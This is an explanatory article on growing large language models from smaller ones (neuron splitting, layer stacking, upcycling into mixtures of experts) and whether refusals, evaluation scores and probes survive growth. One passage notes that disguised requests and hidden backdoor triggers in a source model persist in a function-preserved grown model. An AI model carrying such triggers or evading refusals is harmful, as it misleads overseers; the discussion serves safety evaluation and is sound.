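# Whether safety properties survive when large AI models are grown from smaller ones

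## Ways of growing a model and what could carry over

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts. Developers usually start with a model of the final size and random weights. In model growth, they instead use the weights of a smaller model, already trained on a large amount of text, to set the starting weights of a larger one, which they then train further. The smaller model is the *source model*, the larger one is the *grown model*, and the rule that determines the new weights from the old ones is the *growth operator*.

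Before a developer grows a model, people may have trained the source model to refuse harmful requests, measured what it can do, or found internal signals that help them monitor it. Whether the results of this work still hold for the larger model depends on the growth operator, the training that follows, and what the source model had learned by the time it was grown.

### Inside a transformer, and the stages of its training

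Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In a transformer, the design behind almost all large language models, each token has a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long) that passes through a stack of layers. Researchers call this running vector the *residual stream*. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sunk Costs*, write the step from one layer to the next as

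$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l),$$

where $x_l$ is the vector that arrives at layer $l$ and $f_l(x_l)$ is that layer's contribution. The addition matters for growth. If a new layer contributes zero, the vector passes through it unchanged, and the deeper model gives exactly the output of the shallower one.

Inside a layer, attention comes first. It brings information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector, so that a pronoun can pick up the name it stands for. The feed-forward layer then works on each token by itself. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Marco-MoE*, give the usual modern form,

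$$Y = \big(\mathrm{Act}(XW_{gate}) \odot XW_{up}\big)\,W_{down},$$

in which two weight matrices stretch the vector to a greater length, a nonlinear function acts on one of the two results, the two combine entry by entry, and a third matrix shrinks the product back. In the small model that Jiang and colleagues start from, 1,024 numbers become 3,072 and then 1,024 again. Before both attention and the feed-forward layer, a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard magnitude. A growth operator that changes how many numbers the vector holds has to allow for that step, or the grown model will compute something different from the source model.

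Many recent models replace the single feed-forward layer with a *mixture of experts*, which consists of many parallel feed-forward networks and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Such a model can store far more weights than it uses on any one token. Models without a mixture of experts are called *dense*.

Developers save the weights at intervals during training, and each saved copy is a *checkpoint*. Pretraining comes first and takes most of the compute. The model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, and nobody has deliberately trained it to refuse anything. *Continued pretraining* is more next-token training that starts from an existing checkpoint, often on a different mix of text. *Post-training* turns a base model into a chat model through example conversations and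 reinforcement learning, and developers normally teach refusals at this stage. The stages now overlap somewhat. Jiang and colleagues, for instance, mix instruction-and-answer data into pretraining, so a base model may have seen a good deal of assistant-like text before post-training begins.

### Wider, deeper, or more experts

Growth operators fall into three families. Some widen the model, so that the residual stream or the layers that process it hold more numbers. Some make it deeper by adding layers, usually copies of trained ones. The rest add experts, either by *upcycling*, which copies a dense model's feed-forward layers into several experts, or by enlarging an existing mixture of experts. The terminology is unsettled and can mislead. For example, Wang and colleagues use "width growth" for adding experts, although the residual stream stays the same size.

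Growing a model is attractive because it reuses compute that has already been spent. Developers often produce small checkpoints while tuning settings or running preliminary tests, then throw most of them away. Wang and colleagues propose recycling them. They grew a mixture-of-experts model from 17 billion parameters to 35 billion and then to 70 billion, over one trillion training tokens in all. It scored 6.18 points higher on average, a relative gain of 10.6%, than a model trained from scratch with the same additional compute. That comparison leaves out the compute used to train the source model. When Wang and colleagues included it in smaller experiments, the grown models performed as well as models trained from scratch or slightly better.

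Two other experiments, both of which added layers, found savings even after counting the compute spent on the smaller model. In *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024), a seven-billion-parameter model made by stacking copies of a shallower one needed 194 billion tokens to reach the loss (prediction error) that a conventionally trained model reached after 300 billion. *InfiX-V1* (2026), which describes a mixture of experts with 209 billion parameters, found that one round of added layers reached a given loss with about 20% less compute. The paper argues for growing models in general because a model of fixed size suits its compute budget at only one point in training, since it is too large early on and too small later.

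Widening has a weaker record. *Stacking Your Transformers* also tested four ways of widening a 400-million-parameter model, and none of them beat training from scratch. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (Mallik, Janowski and colleagues, 2026) reported gains from widening dense models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, most reliably when the size was doubled. The gains shrank as training went on, and beyond a certain ratio of new size to old, training from scratch was just as fast.

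### How widely developers use growth

Nobody has counted how many production models are grown from smaller ones, and the people who have studied growth disagree about how common it is. Mallik and colleagues write that growth remains "largely absent from production pipelines". They attribute this to practitioners having to adapt growth operators to each architecture, and not knowing how far they can safely enlarge a checkpoint or how settings such as the learning rate should change when they do. *Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) calls growth an "open secret" that many laboratories practise and few document. Shravan's project grew a small dense model in four stages into a 120-billion-parameter mixture of experts on a single eight-GPU machine.

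In 2024, *Stacking Your Transformers* identified only one large language model, FLM-101B, whose developers had used growth to speed up training. Developers have since publicly described at least two very large models grown from smaller ones. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a 560-billion-parameter model made by stacking two copies of a shallower one. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) is a scientific model with one trillion parameters, made by adding experts to its predecessor to reach four times the size.

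Smaller developers also grow models, often to reach a size that suits their hardware. ServiceNow deepened a 12-billion-parameter model to 15 billion for *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025) and repeated the method for *Apriel-1.5-15B-Thinker* (2025). *KAT-V1* (2025), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, expanded Qwen2.5-32B from 32 billion parameters to 40 billion by duplicating the layers that changed the residual stream least. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes how the Korean telecoms company KT deepened an eight-billion-parameter model to 11.5 billion. *Mamoda2.5* (2026), which presents a multimodal model, upcycled a dense model to avoid training a large mixture of experts from scratch, which it calls "prohibitively expensive". *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) documents built-in support for upcycling in a widely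 used training library, which suggests that developers use the method.

These cases conflict less with Mallik and colleagues' verdict than they seem to, because that study covered widening and these systems gained layers or experts. None of their developers describes widening the residual stream. This suggests that widening has stayed mostly in research papers, while developers have used the other two families in released models, some of them very large.

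The leading closed laboratories rarely publish how they train their models, so it is mostly unknown whether they grow them from smaller ones. Shravan cites OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which disclosed that OpenAI had predicted the model's performance from smaller runs but withheld the method. This is weak evidence of growth, because OpenAI could have made such a forecast from the smaller runs' losses alone, without copying any weights. Explicit denials are about as rare as admissions. One comes from Microsoft AI (2026), which states that it trained its one-trillion-parameter MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch. The disclosed cases therefore set a minimum for how common growth is, and they come disproportionately from developers who release their weights.

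### What could carry over

*Behaviour* is what the model does when people use it. The main behaviour for safety is refusal. Researchers measure it with the *refusal rate*, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines, or the *attack success rate*, the share that it complies with, often after someone has disguised the request.

*Evaluation results* are the recorded scores of one checkpoint, including scores on tests for dangerous abilities. Carrying a result over means relying on the source model's score without testing the grown model. A finding that the source model could *not* do something is especially likely to become outdated, because developers grow models to make them more capable. In a test on a 16-billion-parameter model, the *InfiX-V1* developers found that added layers raised the average benchmark score by 4.8 points over an ungrown model at equal compute.

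*Interpretability findings* are claims about the model's internals. A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. A *sparse autoencoder* is a trained dictionary that splits activations into many features, few of them active at once. A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to the activations to change what the model does. Each of these tools is made for a particular place in the network, such as the residual stream after layer 20. Growth can move that place, duplicate it or change the number of entries in the activation vector there.

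Some of the three can carry over without the others. A grown model may give the same answers as its source model while a probe trained on the source model no longer works, because the layer it was trained on has moved to a different position in the stack. A probe may also keep working after further training has changed the model's answers.

### At growth, after further training, after new post-training

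Whether safety properties survive can depend on when the grown model is tested. The earliest point is right after the growth operator has set the larger model's weights, before training resumes. At that point, whether they survive depends entirely on the operator. If it is *function-preserving*, the grown model gives the same output as the source model on every input, apart from small rounding errors, so it refuses the same requests and gets the same scores. This follows from the definition, so it needs no experiment.

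Many operators lack this property, and developers have little commercial reason to insist on it. Mallik and colleagues got their best results from a method that shrinks the inherited weights to 40% of their value, sets the new ones to zero and adds random noise to all of them. The loss returned to the source model's level within a few steps. But loss is averaged over ordinary text, and harmful requests are a tiny part of that text, so a recovered loss does not show that the model has gone back to refusing them.

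Developers grow a model in order to train it further, and the amount of further training varies widely. *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* used 100 billion tokens immediately after growth, while LongCat-Flash used about 20 trillion in its main stage. Training can be unstable at first. When the *InfiX-V1* developers added layers, the loss jumped and then fell below its old level within 100 training steps. When they added experts, recovery took much longer. A safety test run before the loss recovers would measure an intermediate model that nobody intends to release.

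The last moment is after new post-training, which usually produces the model people use. Refusals at this point may come from the source model, the new post-training or both. To tell these apart, researchers also need measurements from the two earlier moments. Direct evidence on these questions comes from testing models that were actually grown. Tests of fine-tuned or pruned models are indirect evidence, as are comparisons of separately trained models of different sizes.

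How much can carry over depends on the stage of the training pipeline at which the model is grown. For four of the models above, the developers give enough detail to identify that stage.

| Grown model | What changed | State of the source model | Training after growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* | 14 layers to 28 | tens of billions of tokens into pretraining | about 20 trillion tokens in the main stage, then further stages |
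| *InfiX-V1* | layers and experts, in four steps | still in pretraining at every step | the rest of a 13.36-trillion-token run, then post-training |
| Jiang and colleagues | 0.6 billion parameters to 8 and 17.3 billion | finished base model | about 5 trillion tokens, then post-training |
| *Apriel-1.5-15B-Thinker* | 40 layers to 48 | finished base model | continued pretraining, then fine-tuning on example answers |

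In all four cases, growth came before post-training, so the source model had little or no trained refusal behavior to pass on. LongCat-Flash is the extreme case because its source model was trained on well under one percent as much text as the grown model. A base model can pass on only the effects of its pretraining, some of which are relevant to safety. For example, KT used a classifier to remove toxic documents from its Korean web text before training Mi:dm 2.0. A grown model keeps the effect of such filtering only if its later training text is equally clean.

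The best time to grow a model depends on how the compute budget is set. Wang and colleagues found that with a fixed amount of *additional* compute, later checkpoints made better source models. With a fixed *total*, very late growth did worse because too little compute remained for the larger model. The LongCat-Flash developers likewise suspect that training the small model for too long hurts the large one. A laboratory that plans a whole run in advance will therefore tend to grow the model early, before any safety work has been done. A developer who starts from somebody else's finished checkpoint has good reason to choose a well-trained one.

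That checkpoint may well be a chat model, since companies that release open weights often publish a chat version alongside the base model, and growth operators work on either. Growth then starts from a model with trained refusals, a measured refusal rate and perhaps published probes. A function-preserving operator keeps the refusals intact at first, but it is an open question how much of them survives later training, which can erode refusals even when nobody intends it.

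When a model is grown from a base model, its safety depends entirely on the new post-training, and developers differ in how much of that training they devote to safety. ServiceNow trained *Apriel-1.5-15B-Thinker* on example answers, including some on security and content moderation, and used no reinforcement learning. It acknowledged that it had put performance first and that safety mitigations were "not pursued to the same depth". The *InfiX-V1* developers tested their base model on 23 benchmarks and their post-trained model on 24, covering knowledge, mathematics, coding and agent tasks, but none of the benchmarks tests whether the model refuses harmful requests.

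## Widening layers and adding new ones

The idea of growing a network without changing its output comes from image recognition. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, wanted researchers to be able to try a larger design without training it from nothing. They required that

$$f(x;\theta) = g(x;\theta') \quad \text{for all } x,$$

where $f$ is the source model with weights $\theta$ and $g$ is the grown model with weights $\theta'$. The condition covers every possible input, including requests that no safety tester has thought of. A benchmark score, by contrast, covers only the questions in the benchmark. Some growth operators meet the condition exactly, some nearly, and some of the most popular ones not at all.

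### Splitting a neuron

A neuron computes one of the numbers in a layer's output. It multiplies its inputs by incoming weights, adds the products and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. The next layer multiplies the result by an outgoing weight. Suppose a neuron has one incoming weight of 2 and one outgoing weight of 3. Its nonlinear function keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. An input of 1 becomes 2, and the neuron contributes 6 to the next layer.

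To widen the layer, Net2Net copies the neuron, including its incoming weight, and splits the outgoing weight evenly between the copies. Each copy has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 1.5. For an input of 1, each contributes 3, and the total is again 6. Both copies receive the same input, so they always compute the same value, and their contributions add up to that of the original neuron.

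The general rule uses a map $g$ that assigns to each neuron $j$ in the wider layer the old neuron it copies. Old neurons map to themselves, and the extra ones pick an old neuron at random. If $W^{(i)}$ holds the weights into the layer and $W^{(i+1)}$ the weights out of it, the new weights are

$$U^{(i)}_{k,j} = W^{(i)}_{k,g(j)}, \qquad U^{(i+1)}_{j,h} = \frac{1}{|\{x : g(x)=g(j)\}|}\,W^{(i+1)}_{g(j),h}.$$

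The fraction divides each outgoing weight by the number of copies, so if a neuron has three copies, each carries a third of the original weight. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens tried this on an image classifier. The widened network reached the same final accuracy as a network of the same size trained from scratch, and reached it sooner.

### Where normalisation gets in the way

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2021) adapted the method to transformers in *bert2BERT*. They worked mainly with BERT, an early language model that fills in hidden words. Every layer of a transformer adds to the same residual stream, so they had to map new entries to old ones in the same way throughout the stream. They copied whole attention heads, which are the parallel units inside an attention layer.

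Widening the residual stream from 384 numbers to 768 left the loss at 1.89, and widening it from 512 to 768 raised the loss from 1.67 to 1.70. These are good results compared with copying the old weights into a larger matrix and filling the rest at random, which gave losses of 9.05 and 6.45. A completely random model scored about 10.4. The loss increased slightly in the second case, so the widened model no longer computed exactly the same function.

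Chen, Yin and colleagues attributed the gap to normalisation and ignored it as too small to matter for training. In *Masked Structural Growth for 2x Faster Language Model Pre-training*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explained how it arises. BERT's layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. For example, the vector (1, 2, 6) has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 2.16, so normalisation turns the 6 into 1.39. Widening the vector to five entries by copying the second and the first gives (1, 2, 6, 2, 1). The mean falls to 2.4 and the standard deviation to 1.85, so the 6 becomes 1.94. Splitting the outgoing weights cannot correct this, because the size of the distortion varies with the input.

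The distortion disappears if every entry gets the same number of copies, because the mean and standard deviation then don't change. This fits the *bert2BERT* results, since every entry can be duplicated when widening from 384 to 768 but not from 512 to 768.

HyperCloning, a method from Apple, accepts this restriction and multiplies the width only by whole numbers. As Samragh, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Smart*, describe it, the residual stream of a doubled model holds two full copies of the old vector $x$, and each inner weight matrix $W$ becomes four blocks:

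$$\begin{bmatrix} W/2 & W/2 \\ W/2 & W/2 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} x \\ x \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} Wx \\ Wx \end{bmatrix}.$$

The output is again two copies of the source model's, so the same argument applies at the next layer, and the final scores for each possible next token match the source model's. Samragh and colleagues widened three openly available models this way, one from 350 million parameters to 1.3 billion.

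Masked growth, the method of Yao and colleagues, allows any new width. It gives every entry a mask value, 1 for old entries and 0 for new ones. The normalisation step computes its mean and standard deviation from the old entries only, and multiplying by the mask then sets the new entries to zero before they reach the next layer, so the new weights can start at any value. During training, the developer gradually raises the new masks to 1, when the model becomes an ordinary wide transformer. The guarantee of unchanged output therefore holds only while the new masks are at zero. As they rise, the new neurons start to affect the output, which can change the model's behaviour in addition to any change from the training updates. Yao and colleagues reported training BERT up to 2.2 times faster and GPT-2 1.4 times faster than from scratch. The developers of FLM-101B, the early grown language model,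 used operators derived from this work.

Many newer models use a simpler normalisation that is easier to handle, dividing by the root mean square of the entries without subtracting anything. Gesmundo and Maile (2023), in *Composable Function-Preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures*, start all new residual-stream entries at zero. If the vector grows from 1,024 entries to 4,096, the sum of the squares stays the same but the average runs over four times as many entries, so the root mean square halves and every normalised value doubles. Halving the learned scale factors in the normalisation layer cancels the effect exactly. For a general change of width from $h$ to $\hat h$, the factor is $\sqrt{h}/\sqrt{\hat h}$. Gesmundo and Maile proved that this method preserves the model's function exactly, as do five other ways of enlarging a transformer, including adding attention heads, lengthening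 the inner vector of the feed-forward layer and adding whole layers. Exact preservation is therefore possible with normalisation, but someone has to work out the correction for each architecture.

### Why identical copies need noise

Perfect copies have a serious drawback: ordinary training keeps them identical, so two copies can do only what one neuron could. Suppose that training is pushing down the output of the earlier neuron with weights 2 and 3, and that the loss rises by 1 for each unit of output. For each copy, the gradient (the direction and strength of the push on a weight) is 1.5 for the incoming weight and 2 for the outgoing one. Because both copies get the same push, they remain identical after every update unless something treats them differently.

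Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *μpscaling Small Models*, proved a stronger result. If the developer also rescales the learning rate and other optimiser settings in a particular way, and trains both models on the same data, the widened model computes the same function as the small one at every step of training. In the example, with a learning rate of 0.1, one update changes the original neuron's weights from 2 and 3 to 1.7 and 2.8, so its output falls from 6 to 4.76. Under the theorem, the widened layer uses a rate of 0.2 for incoming weights and 0.05 for outgoing ones. Each copy's weights become 1.7 and 1.4, so each copy contributes 2.38 and the total is also 4.76.

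If the copies stayed identical through further training, anyone could learn how the large model behaves by testing the small one, which would be ideal for safety. But the large model would take more compute to run and never do anything the small one could not, so growth is useful only if the copies diverge.

Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens therefore recommended adding a little random noise to every copy but the first, except in networks trained with dropout, which already treats the copies differently by switching off random neurons at each step. With the noise, the grown network matches the source model only approximately. Ma and colleagues also add noise after copying, and they derive how large it should be at each width for the old signal to survive and the new neurons to be useful.

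Noise can be added to a widened layer without initially changing its output. One variant of HyperCloning adds a random matrix $\eta$ to one block and subtracts it from the adjacent block, giving $W/2+\eta$ and $W/2-\eta$. Both blocks initially multiply the same vector, so the noise cancels in the output even though the weights differ. Samragh and colleagues found that this brought little benefit over plain copies, because their plain copies became different during training without added noise. Their similarity started at its maximum and fell in most layers, probably because of dropout or a similar source of randomness.

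In one variant of their method, Chen, Yin and colleagues filled part of each widened layer with weights from the layer above. They knew that this "somewhat violates" preservation, but preferred it because the model then trained faster.

### New layers that do nothing at first

Adding layers without changing the output is easier, because the developer only has to make each new layer contribute zero to the residual stream.

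*LLAMA PRO* (2024) added layers to the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 without changing its output. Its developers divided the model's 32 layers into eight groups of four and inserted a copy of each group's last layer right after the original, which brought the model to 40 layers and 8.3 billion parameters. In each copy, they set the last matrix of the attention part and the last matrix of the feed-forward part to zero. Everything before those matrices still computes as in the original layer, but multiplying by zero discards the result.

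Whether a new layer can learn depends on which of its weights start at zero. An earlier method zeroed the scale factors of the normalisation layers rather than the output matrices, which also keeps the new layer from changing the model's output. In Llama's architecture, however, those scale factors then have a gradient of exactly zero, so training cannot change them. Zeroed output matrices can be trained because they receive nonzero inputs from the copied weights before them. The first training step changes these matrices, and the rest of the layer can learn from then on.

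The developers then froze the old layers and trained the eight new ones on 80 billion tokens of code and mathematics. The share of programming problems solved on the HumanEval test rose from 13% to 29%, while scores on MMLU (general knowledge) and HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) rose or fell by about a point or less. Even with the old layers frozen, the guarantee ends with the first update, because each new layer then changes the vector that the next old layer receives.

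A gate does the same job as a zeroed matrix. Yao and colleagues compute the output of a new layer as

$$x_n = c \odot \mathrm{Layer}_n(x_{n-1}) + (1-c)\odot x_{n-1},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. At $c=0$ the model skips the layer, and at $c=1$ it uses the layer in full. The gate also works in BERT-style models, which normalise *after* the addition. Zeroing the normalisation scales in such a model would wipe out the entire vector.

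### Copied layers that change the output at once

Developers have mostly used cruder operators for their larger models. These operators copy trained layers and leave the copies fully active, so the grown model applies some of the same layers to each token twice, and its output is not guaranteed to match the original model's.

The simplest way to add layers is stacking, in which the entire source model runs and its output vector then goes through a second copy of all the layers. This creates a problem where the two copies meet. In a 32-layer model, layer 1 normally receives token vectors that no layer has processed. After stacking, the second copy of layer 1 receives the output of layer 32, which it was not trained to process.

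Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *SOLAR 10.7B*, tried to soften the seam, and called their method depth up-scaling. They started from the 32 layers of Mistral 7B, made a second copy, removed the last eight layers from the first copy and the first eight from the second, and joined what was left:

$$2 \times (32 - 8) = 48 \text{ layers}.$$

The token vector now passes through layers 1 to 24 and then through layers 9 to 32. Layer 9 follows layer 24, a jump back of 15 positions instead of 31. The middle 16 layers run twice, and the eight at each end run once. Even so, the model at first performed worse than its source. It recovered quickly with continued pretraining, and the finished base model averaged 66.0 on six benchmarks, against 61.0 for Mistral 7B. *XMainframe* (2024) applied the same recipe to a 30-layer coding model, removing six layers from each copy to reach 48 again.

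To choose which layers to duplicate for Mi:dm 2.0, KT measured the cosine similarity between the token vector before and after each layer. This similarity is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, and it was close to 1 from the 7th layer to the 29th. Running a layer twice should do little damage if the layer barely turns the vector. KT says it duplicated this range to go from 32 layers to 48. Duplicating all 23 layers would give 55, so KT must have copied only 16 of them or removed others, and it does not specify which.

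KT also tested the grown model before any retraining, which few developers report. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* gives these scores:

| Benchmark | Source model | Right after growth | After 100 billion more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 51.94 | 52.05 | 62.61 |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 74.98 | 74.43 | 79.36 |
| KMMLU (knowledge, in Korean) | 29.36 | 29.60 | 47.67 |
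| HAERAE (Korean language and culture) | 56.18 | 56.82 | 78.19 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 14.48 | 12.89 | 49.20 |

Four of the five scores moved by less than one point. The score on GSM8K, the mathematics test, fell by 1.6 points, about a ninth of its value. The other four tests are multiple choice, while GSM8K requires a written solution, where one wrong step can spoil the rest. That may explain the difference, although the drop is small enough that chance could account for some of it. Even if a grown model still scores 52% on a test, it may get a somewhat different set of questions right.

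### What preservation guarantees, and what it leaves out

A chat model grown with an exactly function-preserving operator keeps the source model's flaws as well as its refusals. A disguised request that got past the source model's refusals also gets past the grown model's, and a hidden trigger planted in the source's training data still works. Right after growth, the developer needs to check that the operator was implemented correctly, and comparing the two models' outputs on a sample of prompts would catch most mistakes.

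Nearly preserving a model's function gives less assurance of safety than it seems to. The rise in loss from 1.67 to 1.70 in *bert2BERT* means the probability the model gave to the correct word fell by about 3% on average. This would make no visible difference for most inputs, but the grown model could answer a request that the source model only just refused. The small noise in Net2Net could have the same effect.

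Even when growing a model preserves its outputs exactly, it may change the activations that probes read and the way the model responds to training. Two models with identical outputs can change differently under the same fine-tuning, and Ma and colleagues needed both rescaled settings and noise-free copies to keep a widened model matched to its source during training. If tests showed that the source model's refusals were hard to remove by fine-tuning, that result would not necessarily hold for the larger model.

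Neither the refusals nor the flaws are certain to survive stacking or depth up-scaling. Running the middle layers twice might weaken a refusal, or it might break an attack that depended on the old model's exact behaviour. Nobody can predict which, so the developer has to treat the grown model as untested. There is little direct evidence on how large the effect is. The developers of SOLAR and Mi:dm 2.0 grew base models and tested them on ordinary benchmarks, not on refusals. KT's scores suggest that a careful choice of layers can keep a model close to its source on average, but its mathematics score is a reason not to assume the same for written answers, which include refusals.

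### Why developers may give up the guarantee

Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens valued preservation because the larger network performs as well as the source model from the start, so any improvement during training is an improvement over the source model. Later work has found that this head start makes little difference in the end.

*Stacking Your Transformers* offers the most direct comparison. Du and colleagues tried four growth operators on both width and depth, growing every model to 1.1 billion parameters. All four were unsuccessful for widening. Stacking layers, which does not preserve the smaller model's function, did best, training 49.1% faster than a model trained from scratch. Widening by splitting neurons, which the paper classes as strictly function-preserving, was 0.7% slower than training from scratch.

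They then deliberately damaged the function-preserving operator by mixing 20% random weights into the new neurons. After 40 billion tokens, the damaged version's average accuracy was 0.41 points higher than the exact version's, and its prediction error was slightly lower. Adding 20% noise to stacking also helped a little, but adding more hurt badly. So some departure from the old function is harmless or useful, but the inherited weights still matter a lot.

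Samragh and colleagues interpret the poor results for widening differently, describing the widening operators in that comparison as *not* preserving. Their own preserving method reached the final accuracy of a randomly initialised model two to four times faster. The two groups also counted compute differently, which may explain more of the disagreement. *Stacking Your Transformers* started from a source model trained on 10 billion tokens and included that compute in the comparison. Samragh and colleagues downloaded finished models, one of them trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, and did not count the compute used to train them. Preserving operators may work well for a developer who, like them, already has a good checkpoint.

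Mallik and colleagues tested the matter on widening alone. Their method of shrunken old weights, zeroed new ones and added noise, called shrink-zero-perturb, sets the weights of the larger model to

$$\theta_{\text{target}} = \lambda\,\mathcal{G}(\theta_{\text{base}}) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ pads the old weight matrices with zeros to the new size, $\lambda$ is 0.4, and the noise has a standard deviation of one over the square root of the width. Each step has a purpose. Zero-padding on its own nearly preserves the function, but the new neurons produce nothing and have no outgoing weights, so their gradients are zero and they never start to learn. The noise wakes them up. The shrinking keeps the old neurons from drowning them out.

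The change to the source model is drastic. In the single-neuron example, the weights 2 and 3 become 0.8 and 1.2, and the output falls from 6 to 0.96 before any noise is added. Normalisation undoes part of this in a real transformer, but the resulting function is still very different from the source model's.

Mallik and colleagues' shrink-zero-perturb method consistently reached a lower loss than Net2Net on models of up to 610 million parameters. The noise was essential. When they grew a model from 32 million parameters to 286 million, the final loss was 2.76 without noise and 2.46 with it. The amount of noise mattered far less, and even a tiny amount brought the loss down to 2.50. They also found that Net2Net's weight matrices stayed closer to their starting structure and made less use of the added capacity, as we would expect from the argument about identical copies.

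The gains depend on how much larger the new model is and how long it trains. Mallik and colleagues recommend doubling the size for anyone who cannot test for the largest useful ratio for their own models. They trained for 10, 20 or 30 tokens per parameter and found the gains most dependable up to 20, which is 24 billion tokens for a model of 1.2 billion parameters. Preserving the source model's function still had one practical benefit. In small test networks, learning rates tuned on the source model and reused unchanged worked better after Net2Net than after shrink-zero-perturb.

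All of these studies judged growth operators by loss, benchmark accuracy and training speed. Those measures give a developer little reason to insist on function preservation and some reason to avoid it. They do not capture that, without preservation, the grown model is no longer guaranteed to refuse what the source model refused. That guarantee matters mainly when the source is a chat model, because growth may then remove refusals that somebody has already trained and tested.

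For added layers, though, preserving the model's function seems to sacrifice little of the training speed-up. The main comparison in *Stacking Your Transformers* is between stacking and widening, which differ both in whether they preserve the function and in whether they add depth, so it can't isolate the effect of either. Among the methods that add depth, adding layers with zeroed parameters, which should leave the output unchanged at first, gave a speed-up of 46.6%, against 49.1% for stacking. If this result, from a single test at 1.1 billion parameters, holds at larger sizes, a developer who wants to add layers to a chat model without initially disturbing its refusals would lose only a small part of the speed-up.

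## Turning a dense model into a mixture of experts

Widening or deepening a model makes it slower to run, because every token passes through the added weights. A mixture of experts avoids most of this slowdown. DeepSeek-V3, for example, stores 685 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion on any one token, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*. Upcycling creates a mixture of experts with little compute by copying a dense model's feed-forward layers, and further training can change each copy differently.

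### How the router picks experts

The router in a mixture-of-experts layer is a small matrix that turns a token's vector $x$ into one score per expert. A function called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The layer then runs only the experts with the $k$ largest numbers, which is known as top-$k$ selection, and outputs

$$\mathrm{MoE}(x) = \sum_{i \in \mathrm{TopK}} g_i(x)\,E_i(x),$$

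where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i(x)$ is its weight in the sum, or gate.

Suppose four experts get gates of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and $k$ is 2. The layer adds 0.4 times the first expert's output to 0.3 times the second's. These two gates add up to 0.7, and some models rescale them to add up to 1 while others leave them unchanged. In an upcycled model, this choice affects whether the source model's behaviour survives the conversion.

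Each mixture-of-experts layer has its own router, which assigns each token separately, so two words in one sentence can go to different experts. Routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts. To prevent this, developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, called the load-balancing loss.

### The original recipe

In *Sparse Upcycling*, Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022) converted T5, a family of Google language models, into mixtures of experts. They replaced every other feed-forward layer with 32 experts, each an exact copy of the layer it replaced, and copied all the other layers unchanged. Only the routers were new, which started with small random weights. They then continued training the whole model with the original settings. The smallest T5 grew from 248 million parameters to 2 billion.

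After additional training equal to about half of what the source models had received, the upcycled models scored 1.5 to 2 points higher than their dense counterparts on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. A mixture of experts trained from scratch needed about 120% of the source model's training compute to catch up.

Some of the improvement after upcycling comes from more training. *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (He, Khattar and colleagues, 2024) separates the effect of training from that of upcycling, using Nvidia's Nemotron-4 15B, which scored 59.3% on the knowledge test MMLU. After another trillion tokens, the dense model reached 65.3%. An upcycled version trained on the same tokens reached 66.2% with the same compute per token, and another that used more compute reached 67.6%. Most of the gain would have happened without upcycling, so the original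 score would have been out of date either way.

### When the copies reproduce the old layer

Let $F(x)$ be the output of the original feed-forward layer. Right after copying, every expert computes $F(x)$, so the new layer gives

$$\sum_i g_i(x)\,F(x) = F(x)\sum_i g_i(x).$$

If the gates add up to 1, the result is $F(x)$, whichever experts the router picks. Liew, Kato and Takase (2025) use this fact in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* to explain why an upcycled model starts with the same loss as its source, even though its routers are random. A chat model upcycled this way would initially refuse exactly the same requests as its source.

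The guarantee fails if a token reaches no expert, because that token skips the layer. In part of their model, Komatsuzaki and colleagues let the experts choose tokens, so some tokens went to several experts and others to none. In their tests on image models, performance dropped on conversion, and the drop was larger when they used more experts or converted layers near the input.

The guarantee also fails if the gates do not add up to 1. Take eight experts and a new router that has almost no preference, so softmax gives each expert 1/8. If the layer applies softmax first and then keeps two experts, its output is

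$$\tfrac18 F(x) + \tfrac18 F(x) = \tfrac14 F(x).$$

The layer now adds a quarter of what it used to add to the residual stream, so the developer has to multiply its output by 4 to restore the original scale.

Selecting the two experts first and applying softmax only to their scores avoids the problem, because the two gates then add up to 1. But He et al. found that models trained better with softmax first, perhaps because the gates then keep information about the size of the router's scores. They kept that order and scaled the experts' weights to correct the output. Their 15-billion-parameter model uses an activation function that squares positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so multiplying both of an expert's weight matrices by $s$ multiplies its output by $s^2 \cdot s = s^3$. To increase the output by a factor of 4, $s$ must be the cube root of 4, about 1.59.

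This correction is exact only if the selected gates sum to 1/4. If a random router gives the two chosen experts gates of 0.15 and 0.14, for example, the corrected layer outputs $1.16\,F(x)$. The grown model then starts close to its source but may not give the same answers.

Komatsuzaki and colleagues also tried rescaling the gates so that they add up to 1. This helped their image models, but the language model's average SuperGLUE score was 78.8 with rescaling and 79.3 without, so they did not use it in the language models.

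### Cutting a layer into smaller experts

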